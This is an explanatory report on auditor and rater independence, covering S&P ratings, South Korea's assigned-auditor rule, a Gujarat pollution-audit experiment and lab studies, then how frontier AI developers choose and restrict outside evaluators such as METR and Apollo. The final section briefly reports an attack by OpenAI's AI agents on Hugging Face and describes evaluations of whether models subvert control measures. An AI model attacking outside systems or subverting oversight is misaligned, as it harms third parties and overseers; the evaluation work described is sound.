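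This is close to a direct test of the theory that reputation keeps agencies honest. S&P had damaged its reputation with issuers by being unreliable, and offering better grades seems to have been the quickest way to repair it. The study cannot show that leniency caused the recovery, since issuers may have forgiven S&P with time. But S&P offered those better grades only a few years after its mortgage ratings collapsed, while a new regulator was watching.

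The SEC brought a case over the same market in January 2015. It found that S&P had told investors it used one method to measure whether borrowers could cover their loan payments but had used a more lenient one for eight deals in 2011. After issuers stopped hiring it, S&P relaxed its criteria and published research suggesting that bonds it rated AAA would survive another Great Depression. The SEC said the research rested on flawed assumptions. S&P paid more than $58m to settle the SEC's charges and another $19m to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed not to rate this type of deal for a year.

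The one-year ban may have mattered more than the fine. Issuers had taken business away from the agency in 2011, and the regulator in effect did the same for one year, but this time for leniency. Two weeks later S&P agreed to pay $1.375bn to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states over its ratings before the crisis. So *L* was considerable in the end, but the settlement came about eight years after the ratings in question.

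### Private ratings for insurers

The most recent dispute concerns "private letter ratings", which agencies can give to loans that do not trade publicly and which only the borrower, the lenders and the regulators see. A US insurer must hold more capital against a riskier bond, and its regulators usually measure the risk by the rating.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer must hold $1.50 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated BBB and $4.50 for every $100 rated BB. On $1bn of bonds, the better rating frees $30m of capital, so the insurer wants a high rating as much as the borrower does. The insurer's policyholders, who depend on the rating being right, have no part in choosing the agency.

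In November 2025 the chairman of UBS, Colm Kelleher, compared insurers' use of small rating agencies with the ratings shopping that preceded the 2008 crisis. Insurers and the smaller agencies rejected the comparison. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, has its own analysts who can rate bonds. They reviewed about a hundred privately rated bonds and graded them, on average, nearly three notches below their private ratings. Ratings shopping would produce such a gap, but the association's analysts may also be too strict.

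Since January 2026 these analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three or more notches. The insurer can argue its case. The change works like a backcheck, but the insurer still chooses the agency.

The dispute also exposes a flaw in the Franken-Wicker design, which gave investors a majority of the seats on the assigning board. Insurers are large buyers of structured products and would have had a strong claim to some of those seats. When a high rating saves investors money, a board they control has little reason to favour strict agencies. A lottery would limit the board's influence over individual assignments, but the board would still decide which agencies qualified.

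### Daewoo Shipbuilding and the Korean law

South Korea's reform followed a 2015 scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, one of the world's largest shipbuilders. A ship takes years to build, so a shipyard records revenue in stages, based on the share of the expected total cost it has already spent. Managers can therefore raise reported profits by lowering their estimate of the total cost.

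Suppose a customer will pay $100m for a ship and the yard has spent $40m. If the yard estimates that the whole job will cost $80m, it treats the ship as half finished and records $50m of revenue and a $10m profit. If the true cost will be $110m, the yard will lose $10m and must record that loss at once. The false estimate therefore improves the accounts by $20m without any invented customers or payments. To catch it, an auditor must challenge the managers' estimate of future costs, which is difficult for a firm that those managers can replace.

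Daewoo had understated such costs for years, and it later restated its reported profits for 2013 and 2014 as large losses. Its auditor was Deloitte Anjin, the Korean member of a Big Four network. Korean courts convicted the firm and several of its accountants, finding that they had approved the accounts despite signs that the figures were wrong. The regulator barred the firm from taking on new listed clients for a year.

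Under the new law, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept one assigned by the Financial Services Commission (FSC) for the next three. The rule, known in Korea as "6+3", covers listed companies and some unlisted ones. The company still pays the assigned auditor. In the first round, the FSC assigned Deloitte Anjin itself to Samsung Electronics, which had used another firm, Samil PwC, for about four decades. Only a few firms were large enough to audit Samsung, so the regulator had little more choice than the company would have had.

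The regulator can also assign an auditor at its discretion to companies that look risky. The grounds include changing auditors at least twice in three years, so a company that shops for an auditor can lose the right to choose one. The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* reports that, for the 2026 financial year, 506 companies received notice of an assigned auditor under the 6+3 rule and 724 under the discretionary one.

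### What the six free years do to the auditor's incentives

During the three assigned years the company cannot dismiss its auditor, so *d* is close to zero. The effect on the six years when the company chooses its own auditor depends on whether that auditor expects to return after the assigned years.

In the rotation example, the audit earned $5m a year, exposure cost $300m, and the client's power to dismiss the auditor put 60 percent of the auditor's future profit at risk. If *p* is 0.05, the auditor gains by keeping quiet only when it expects more than $25m of future profit. In the first of the six free years it has five more years left, worth exactly $25m, so it never gains by keeping quiet if it is sure to leave for good. But the company can rehire it after the assigned years, and the prospect of another six-year term, worth $30m, could raise its expected profit above $25m.

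| Chance that the company rehires the old auditor | Free years in which silence pays, *p* = 0.05 | Free years in which silence pays, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 50 percent | 1 to 3 | None |
| 100 percent | 1 to 6 | 1 |

An auditor that is confident of returning has almost as much reason to please the client as it had before the reform. But it should worry about the assigned firm that will examine its work in the meantime. The regulator appoints that firm, so the firm has less reason than an ordinary successor to overlook an old mistake.

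Korean regulators expected assigned auditors to find such mistakes. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'*, they predicted a significant rise in disputes over errors in past accounts and set up a body to settle disagreements between old and new auditors. This suggests that *p* rose, though a new auditor may also demand corrections to protect itself from blame for someone else's figures.

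### Audit quality and fees under assignment

South Korea had assigned auditors to suspect companies since around 1990, so researchers could study the effect long before 6+3. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that companies with assigned auditors had lower discretionary accruals than both companies that chose their own and companies that had changed auditors voluntarily. The second comparison suggests that a change of auditor alone does not explain the difference.

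South Korea also required companies to rotate audit firms between 2006 and 2010, but let them choose the successor. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett, 2014) found that audit quality did not change significantly, while auditors' hours and fees went up. Together, the two studies suggest that what matters is who selects the auditor.

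The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of assigning auditors. The regulator assigned them to companies it already distrusted, and those companies' managers may have become more careful because they knew the regulator was watching. The 6+3 rule allows a better test, since when a company is assigned an auditor depends mainly on the calendar rather than its behaviour.

Much of the evidence cited in favour of 6+3 is weaker than this. The Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily says that observers credit the rule with making accounts more transparent. Supporters cite South Korea's rank in a yearly survey in which the Swiss business school IMD asks executives about accounting in their country. South Korea came last of 63 countries in 2017 and 37th in 2021, but fell to 53rd in 2022, when the rule was fully in force. Executives' answers probably reflect news about scandals at least as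 much as the quality of audits.

The cost is clearer. Seok Woo Jeong, Kooyul Jung and Shin-Woo Lee had already found in 2005 that assigned auditors charged more. Since 2018 companies have complained about large increases in audit hours and fees, and about auditors demanding too many documents. Some of the extra hours may come from the tougher audits the reform was meant to produce. But while assignment took away the client's influence over the findings, it also weakened the client's position in bargaining over fees, because a company could not refuse its auditor.

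Replacing auditors so often can also lower audit quality. Under the discretionary rule, unlisted companies had an assigned auditor for only one or two years and then had to change again. The Asia Business Daily reports that this brought in auditors who knew little about the company or its industry, and that quality suffered. A plan from April 2025 lets the same auditor stay for three years if the company wishes. That solves the unfamiliarity problem, but makes the auditor's second and third years depend on the client's approval.

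### How Korea has relaxed the rule

Business groups want the rule eased and audit firms want it kept, as one would expect, since companies pay the higher fees and auditors receive them.

Before lawmakers passed 6+3, they discussed an alternative that its critics prefer. According to The Asia Business Daily, the company would recommend three audit firms and the regulator would pick one. Companies would be less likely to get an auditor unsuited to their business. But this would bring back most of the problem of companies choosing their own auditors, because they might never recommend a firm with a reputation for strictness. Cowle and Rowe's finding that American audit offices grew more slowly after criticising clients suggests this danger is real.

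The FSC began by narrowing its discretionary powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Significantly Reduce Corporate Burden Related to Accounting Reform* describes a June 2020 proposal to stop assigning auditors to companies merely for poor financial results, such as three years of operating losses. In 2022 the FSC set up a task force that could consider a complete overhaul, but in June 2023 it decided to keep 6+3 for the time being.

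The largest change came in May 2025. Companies with outstanding accounting and audit governance can now apply to postpone the assignment of an auditor for three years, according to The Asia Business Daily. Those that qualify can choose their own auditor for nine years in a row. The FSC preferred this deferral to a permanent exemption, and the deferral gives companies a reason to strengthen their audit committees. But outsiders judge governance largely by structure and procedure, so Enron's audit committee, which had a distinguished chairman, might well have qualified.

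In 2026 the FSC has moved in the other direction in some respects. The Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* describes a February plan to inspect audits that took suspiciously few hours and to assign auditors to more unlisted companies. The plan followed years of complaints that audits took too long.

Draft rules in July would let mid-sized audit firms with good records audit large listed companies, as The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission* reports. This would give the regulator more firms to choose from and reward smaller firms for good records. The largest audit firms would have to set up oversight bodies made up of outsiders. In the United States, the PCAOB had just proposed to drop a similar requirement.

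### Who checks the assigner

Korean audit firms now get some of their work from the FSC, which also supervises them and decides their penalties. Under the February plan, a firm would receive points for even minor violations, and these would count against it when the FSC assigns audits. Firms that report their own violations would have their points halved. These are sensible ways to reward careful work, but they also give firms a reason to avoid annoying the FSC.

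In the test, *d* then becomes the chance of losing assigned work by reporting something the regulator would prefer not to hear. For most companies this hardly matters, since the regulator has no stake in the accounts. But Daewoo Shipbuilding's largest shareholder was a state-owned bank, the Korea Development Bank, and the government had good reasons to keep the shipyard open. An assigned auditor might have felt freer to contradict Daewoo's managers but more reluctant to publish losses that would embarrass the state. No case of this kind is yet known to have arisen under the law.

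The Franken-Wicker amendment had some safeguards against a biased board. Members could not take loans or valuable gifts from agencies, issuers or investors. They could negotiate for a job with one of these parties if they disclosed the talks and stayed out of decisions about that prospective employer. After five years the SEC would report to Congress on whether the board should continue. None of these safeguards would have allowed an outsider to check a particular assignment.

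If a regulator assigns auditors by public lottery, anyone can verify that the draw was fair. Gujarat assigned environmental auditors to factories at random in an experiment that also changed how the auditors were paid. But a random draw ignores which auditors know the industry, and it makes only the assignment fair. Someone still has to decide which audit firms may enter the lottery, and whether to remove one that has just reported something unwelcome.

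## Environmental auditors in Gujarat, and laboratory tests of choosing versus paying

The Korean studies could not cleanly isolate the effect of assigning auditors. In a fair test, a lottery would decide which firms get an assigned auditor and which choose their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test in 2009 and 2010 with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

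### An audit market with a three-year limit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

The court included some safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a tighter limit than Italy's nine years. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports.

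Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800, but plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At these prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the sampling and made up the figures.

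### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this type of audit. A control group of 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways.

They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. They also sent staff from engineering colleges to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, they began paying auditors according to their accuracy.

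In the earlier comparison of *d* × *V* with *p* × *L*, assignment lowers *d* and backchecks raise *p*. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of a backcheck, an auditor that invents the figures for one visit has an 80 percent chance of escaping a backcheck. If it does so on ten visits and the checks are independent, its chance of escaping all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

A single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from day to day, so the researchers based the accuracy pay on averages. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. If the auditor reported 50 milligrams per litre, the backcheck found 150 and the standard deviation was 200, the score was −0.5. They averaged the scores for six measures of water pollution, did the same for three measures of air pollution,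 and then averaged the two results.

The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000. An auditor that consistently exaggerated pollution would also have scored badly. The scheme therefore discouraged false alarms as well as false clean findings, while the threat of punishment for a cover-up discourages only the latter.

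### False reports and real pollution

The researchers also backchecked some control plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gas, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Auditors seem to have picked figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

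The next table covers all the pollutants. The percentages are calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Plants | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

In the control group, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant, which hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. The reform cut false compliance by about 80 percent, but assigned auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

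Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked merely by attracting more honest firms. The researchers also compared the same firms' errors, measured against the backchecks. The difference was in the same direction, but it was based on far fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

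About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the control group, by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. These plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was only slightly over.

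The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300.

A second experiment tested whether the state could get the same result by inspecting plants more often itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes how retired staff of the regulator raised inspections from about two to four a year. The inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.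 The estimates from the two experiments are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced all the changes together, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from the assignment of auditors, the pooled fee, the backchecks or the accuracy pay.

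They do have some indirect evidence about two of the four, accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the control group, interrupting a steady decline. Accuracy pay is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at control plants, where they had not expected any, probably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

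Duflo and colleagues can offer only reasoning about assignment and the pooled fee. A plant that no longer pays its auditor but still chooses it can keep looking for a lenient one. If auditors were backchecked but not assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them work. An assigned auditor paid the old fee could not afford to take the samples. These arguments are plausible, and if they are right, a government that copied only one part of the package might get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

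False reports were very common under the old system despite the three-year limit, so rotation did not solve the problem when plants chose the next auditor. We cannot say that rotation was useless, because there was no comparison group without the limit.

The reform also left plants with one way to influence their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *What Does Reputation Buy?* that 44 percent of control plants hired an environmental consultant in 2010 and, on average, paid more for this than for an audit. Audit firms also sell this advice, and plants in both groups still chose their own consultants. An assigned auditor could therefore still hope for consulting work from a plant it had treated leniently.

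In the same paper, Duflo and colleagues suggest that honest auditors survived in the old market because cleaner plants hired them to show the regulator that they had little to hide. Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy the researchers could measure at control plants, 15 had underreported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were roughly accurate. The accurate firms seemed to earn more, though the sample is too small to be sure, and their clients received fewer costly penalties.

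This partly supports the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. In Gujarat, however, an auditor with a good reputation seems to have been worth paying for mainly if a plant polluted less, and the dirtier plants could hire other auditors.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can change who hires the auditor while keeping the rest of the market the same. Participants play managers, auditors and investors, and their earnings depend on their decisions. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to investors. Auditors then compromised their independence significantly less often. The total gains from trade also appeared to rise, so investors' gains did not come only at the managers' expense.

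Real investors are scattered and would find it hard to hire an auditor together. In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019) gave the job to an independent third party and told auditors they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly even when the third party picked auditors at random, and rose further when it took their past accuracy into account.

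These results are relevant to the SEC's objection that assigned rating agencies would have less reason to do good work. In the laboratory, even a plain lottery produced better audits than letting managers choose, and rewarding accuracy improved them further. But the experimenters knew the right answer to every audit, and a board assigning rating agencies would not have that knowledge. The lottery also came with a reminder of whom the auditor was working for, which may explain some of the improvement.

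Managers may be least willing to hire a strict auditor when one is most needed. In *The Impact of Risk and the Potential for Loss on Managers' Demand*, Hurley, Mayhew and colleagues found that managers were less likely to hire the best available auditor when they faced more risk or might lose money. Misreporting then increased, and investors overpaid by more when managers had hired worse auditors. In American companies, the audit committee is now supposed to hire the auditor, but data on experienced auditors and the people who prepare company accounts, in the working paper *Auditor Hiring Control*, suggest that managers are still involved.

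### Auditors whom a firm chose, paid, or neither

These experiments changed who hired the auditor but were not designed to separate the effect of hiring from the effect of paying. Pensamiento and Valdés (2026) set out to do that in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*. A social audit checks whether a supplier's factory meets standards on matters such as safety, wages and child labour.

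Pensamiento and Valdés describe the game in an online appendix. Each round had two auditors and two firms. A firm was either good or bad, and its auditor saw only an unreliable clue, a set of plates, some of them damaged. The auditor then reported the firm as good or bad. Firms gained tokens from a good report and lost them from a bad one, while a non-profit organisation gained if the report was accurate and lost if it was wrong.

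The auditor always received a fee of 60 tokens. In one version of the game, the firm got an auditor at random and did not pay the fee. In another, the firm still got an auditor at random, but paid the fee by clicking a button. In a third, one of the two firms looked at the auditors' past reports, picked an auditor and paid the fee, and the other firm got the auditor who was left.

Being picked saved an auditor 50 tokens in the first study and 25 in the second. A wrong report carried only a 5 percent chance of a 25-token penalty, an expected cost of 1.25 tokens. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore have called every firm good when firms could choose their auditors, and would otherwise have reported whichever type was more likely.

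One hundred people played auditors in the first study and 90 in the second, for six rounds each.

| Share of reports calling the firm good | Firm chose and paid | Firm only paid | Firm did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Second study, when the clue pointed to a bad firm | 42% | 20% | 21% |

Auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid. In the second study the overall difference was not statistically significant, but it was significant when the clue put the probability of a good firm below one in three. So the firms that most needed a critical report gained most from choosing their auditor. The auditors were still far more honest than pure self-interest would predict. Even when the firm chose them, they reported most of the firms that looked bad as bad.

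The firms used their power to choose much as rating agencies' clients did. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80 percent of the time were chosen in 65 percent of later rounds, compared with 34 to 42 percent for stricter auditors. In a survey afterwards, 85 percent of firms said they preferred auditors with a record of good reports.

Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that stopping suppliers from choosing their auditors might be enough, even if suppliers still pay them. The Franken-Wicker amendment and South Korea's 6+3 rule both rest on this idea. But no version of the game let firms choose without paying, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing alone would have had the same effect. The firm also could not cut the fee, delay it or make it depend on the result. Before 2008, rating agencies often received their full fee only if the issuer used the rating, which gave payment a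 much stronger influence than it had in this game.

### Factory audits that suppliers paid for

Evidence from real social audits suggests that who pays matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by the same large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary such as its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the drop.

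The usual explanation for such a conflict between field and laboratory does not fit this case well. Under that explanation, a study of audits that factories paid for would mostly measure the effect of choice, because whoever pays an auditor normally also chooses it. This is a good reason to be careful with field data in general, but here the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The factories might have chosen the auditor themselves in 751 audits under outside certification schemes, but Short and colleagues say their results hold without these audits.

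S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 also suggests that payment can matter even when those paying have little say over who rates them, as was true of bond issuers then. The rise in S&P's ratings depended on how much money was at stake, whereas Pensamiento and Valdés's game used the same fee throughout. A factory that pays for its own audit may be able to haggle over the price, ask for a shorter visit or hint at future work.

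The effect is also small, and with only about 30 auditors in each version of each study, Pensamiento and Valdés could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Their auditors could be lenient only by calling a bad firm good, whereas a real auditor can leave out one minor violation in twelve.

Payment may not have caused the difference between the factory audits. Brands might have asked a factory to pay once its conditions had improved, in which case auditors would have found fewer violations because there were fewer. The auditing company's staff said in interviews that brands did not decide this way, but nobody assigned the payer at random. On the evidence so far, letting auditees choose their auditors probably does more damage than having them pay. Payment still seems to do some damage, at least when the auditee can influence how much it pays.

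### Unconscious bias or a returned favour

Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that auditors are subject to unconscious bias. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, they argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

In Gujarat the false reports look largely deliberate. An auditor is unlikely to misread an instrument by honest mistake so that the result falls just under the legal limit, and an auditor who reports a reading nobody took is even less likely to be making an honest mistake. Reports also became more accurate as soon as auditors benefited from accuracy, which suggests that they already knew how to do better. But a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation, whereas an accountant estimating what it will cost to finish a ship can be swayed much more easily without noticing.

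Pensamiento and Valdés tested for unconscious bias by asking auditors how likely the firm was to be good. If being chosen had distorted auditors' judgement, those chosen by the firm should have given higher figures. In the first study, the chosen auditors put the chance at 63 percent on average, the same as auditors whom the firm had neither chosen nor paid. Auditors whom the firm only paid gave a lower figure, 56 percent, but this gap did not reappear in the second study. The leniency occurred mainly when auditors thought the firm was probably bad but reported it as good anyway.

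The researchers think reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, is part of the explanation. Auditors who only wanted future work should have been equally lenient towards both firms, because any good report improved their record. Instead, the versions differed most clearly when auditors judged the firm that had the first choice, and among auditors who later said they felt strongly obliged to the firm. In the second study, when the clue was unfavourable or close to even, 69 percent of the auditors who felt strongly obliged gave a good report if the firm had chosen and paid them, compared with 39 percent if it had only paid. Among those who felt little obligation, the figures were 42 and 38 percent.

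This evidence for reciprocity is suggestive at best. Firms deliberately chose auditors with lenient records, so the auditors they chose would probably have been more lenient on average even without gratitude. People who have just given a generous report may also say they felt obliged because it sounds better than saying they wanted the money. A six-round game between strangers is also a weak test of Bazerman's argument, which concerns auditors who have become deeply involved with a client.

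How long an assigned auditor should stay depends on the cause. If the problem is gratitude, an auditor assigned by lottery could safely stay for years, having no favour to return. If auditors grow sympathetic to the client over time, that could affect an assigned auditor too. Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, which could be a sign of familiarity or of returning auditors looking for the same things as last time. The researchers in Gujarat drew new lots every year, but they suggest that longer assignments may suit company audits, where a new auditor first has to learn the client's books.

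## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, choose who evaluates them, whereas plants in Gujarat's reformed system had to accept the auditor they were randomly assigned. Frontier developers invite evaluators voluntarily and can stop inviting any they dislike.

Unlike company auditors, several of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI refuse money from developers, though they accept free use of their models. This is close to the case that Pensamiento and Valdés left out of their experiment, in which the auditee chooses the auditor but pays no fee. Developers also decide what the evaluator may see, and they can often remove part of what it wants to publish.

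### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

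Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can neither pick the examiner nor end the visit.

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

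METR had weaker terms only months earlier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before it was published. Anthropic held a similar veto over an assessment that METR began before the October announcement. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

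Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is harder for Accenture to meet, because in December 2025 it formed a partnership with Anthropic to bring the company's Claude models to large businesses. The SEC's chief accountant has said that similar alliances between audit firms and AI companies put pressure on the independence rules. Accenture has revenue of about $70bn a year and hardly depends on Anthropic. But the Andersen partner who ran the Enron account depended on Enron even though the firm as a whole did not.

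### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. It must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce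 says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable model is often not yet released.

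Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

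Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm this before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

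Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the assessors' access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

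Investigators learned largely from internal e-mails and notes how Andersen sidelined Carl Bass and that S&P worried about losing deals. An assessor who sees only an AI developer's models and test results, and not its internal messages, might find a dangerous behaviour without learning that managers already knew about it.

METR has more freedom in its part of the programme. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

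Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is less like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire could still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a large financial incentive to stay on good terms with the developer it assesses.

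The table compares four of these arrangements. In each, the developer chose the evaluator or agreed to let it in, and paid no fee.

| Evaluator and task | What it may see | What the developer may do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version with fewer safeguards, and its raw reasoning | Approve or refuse the summary |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
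| METR's team inside Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Require redactions in set categories |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Request redactions, and bar results on internal-only models |

### Free computing and the price of access

METR takes no compensation for assessing developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* records about $71m in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

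METR does accept large amounts of free computing. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. It also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The credits were worth less than 1 percent of the $71m, so METR could probably have paid for them.

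However, METR cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists from 2023 to September 2026, it did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator that falls out with a developer can still test the developer's released models, but only with the access an ordinary customer has.

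In the comparison of *d* × *V* with *p* × *L*, *V* is then the value of future access, and *d* is the chance that a harsh report ends it. METR has acknowledged this pressure more openly than all but a few accounting firms have with their clients. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process and some of what it left out.

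Other evaluators do take money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's general approach. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI offers outside assessors funding or subsidised computing, and payment does not depend on the results. This rules out the contingent fees that rating agencies often accepted before 2008, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

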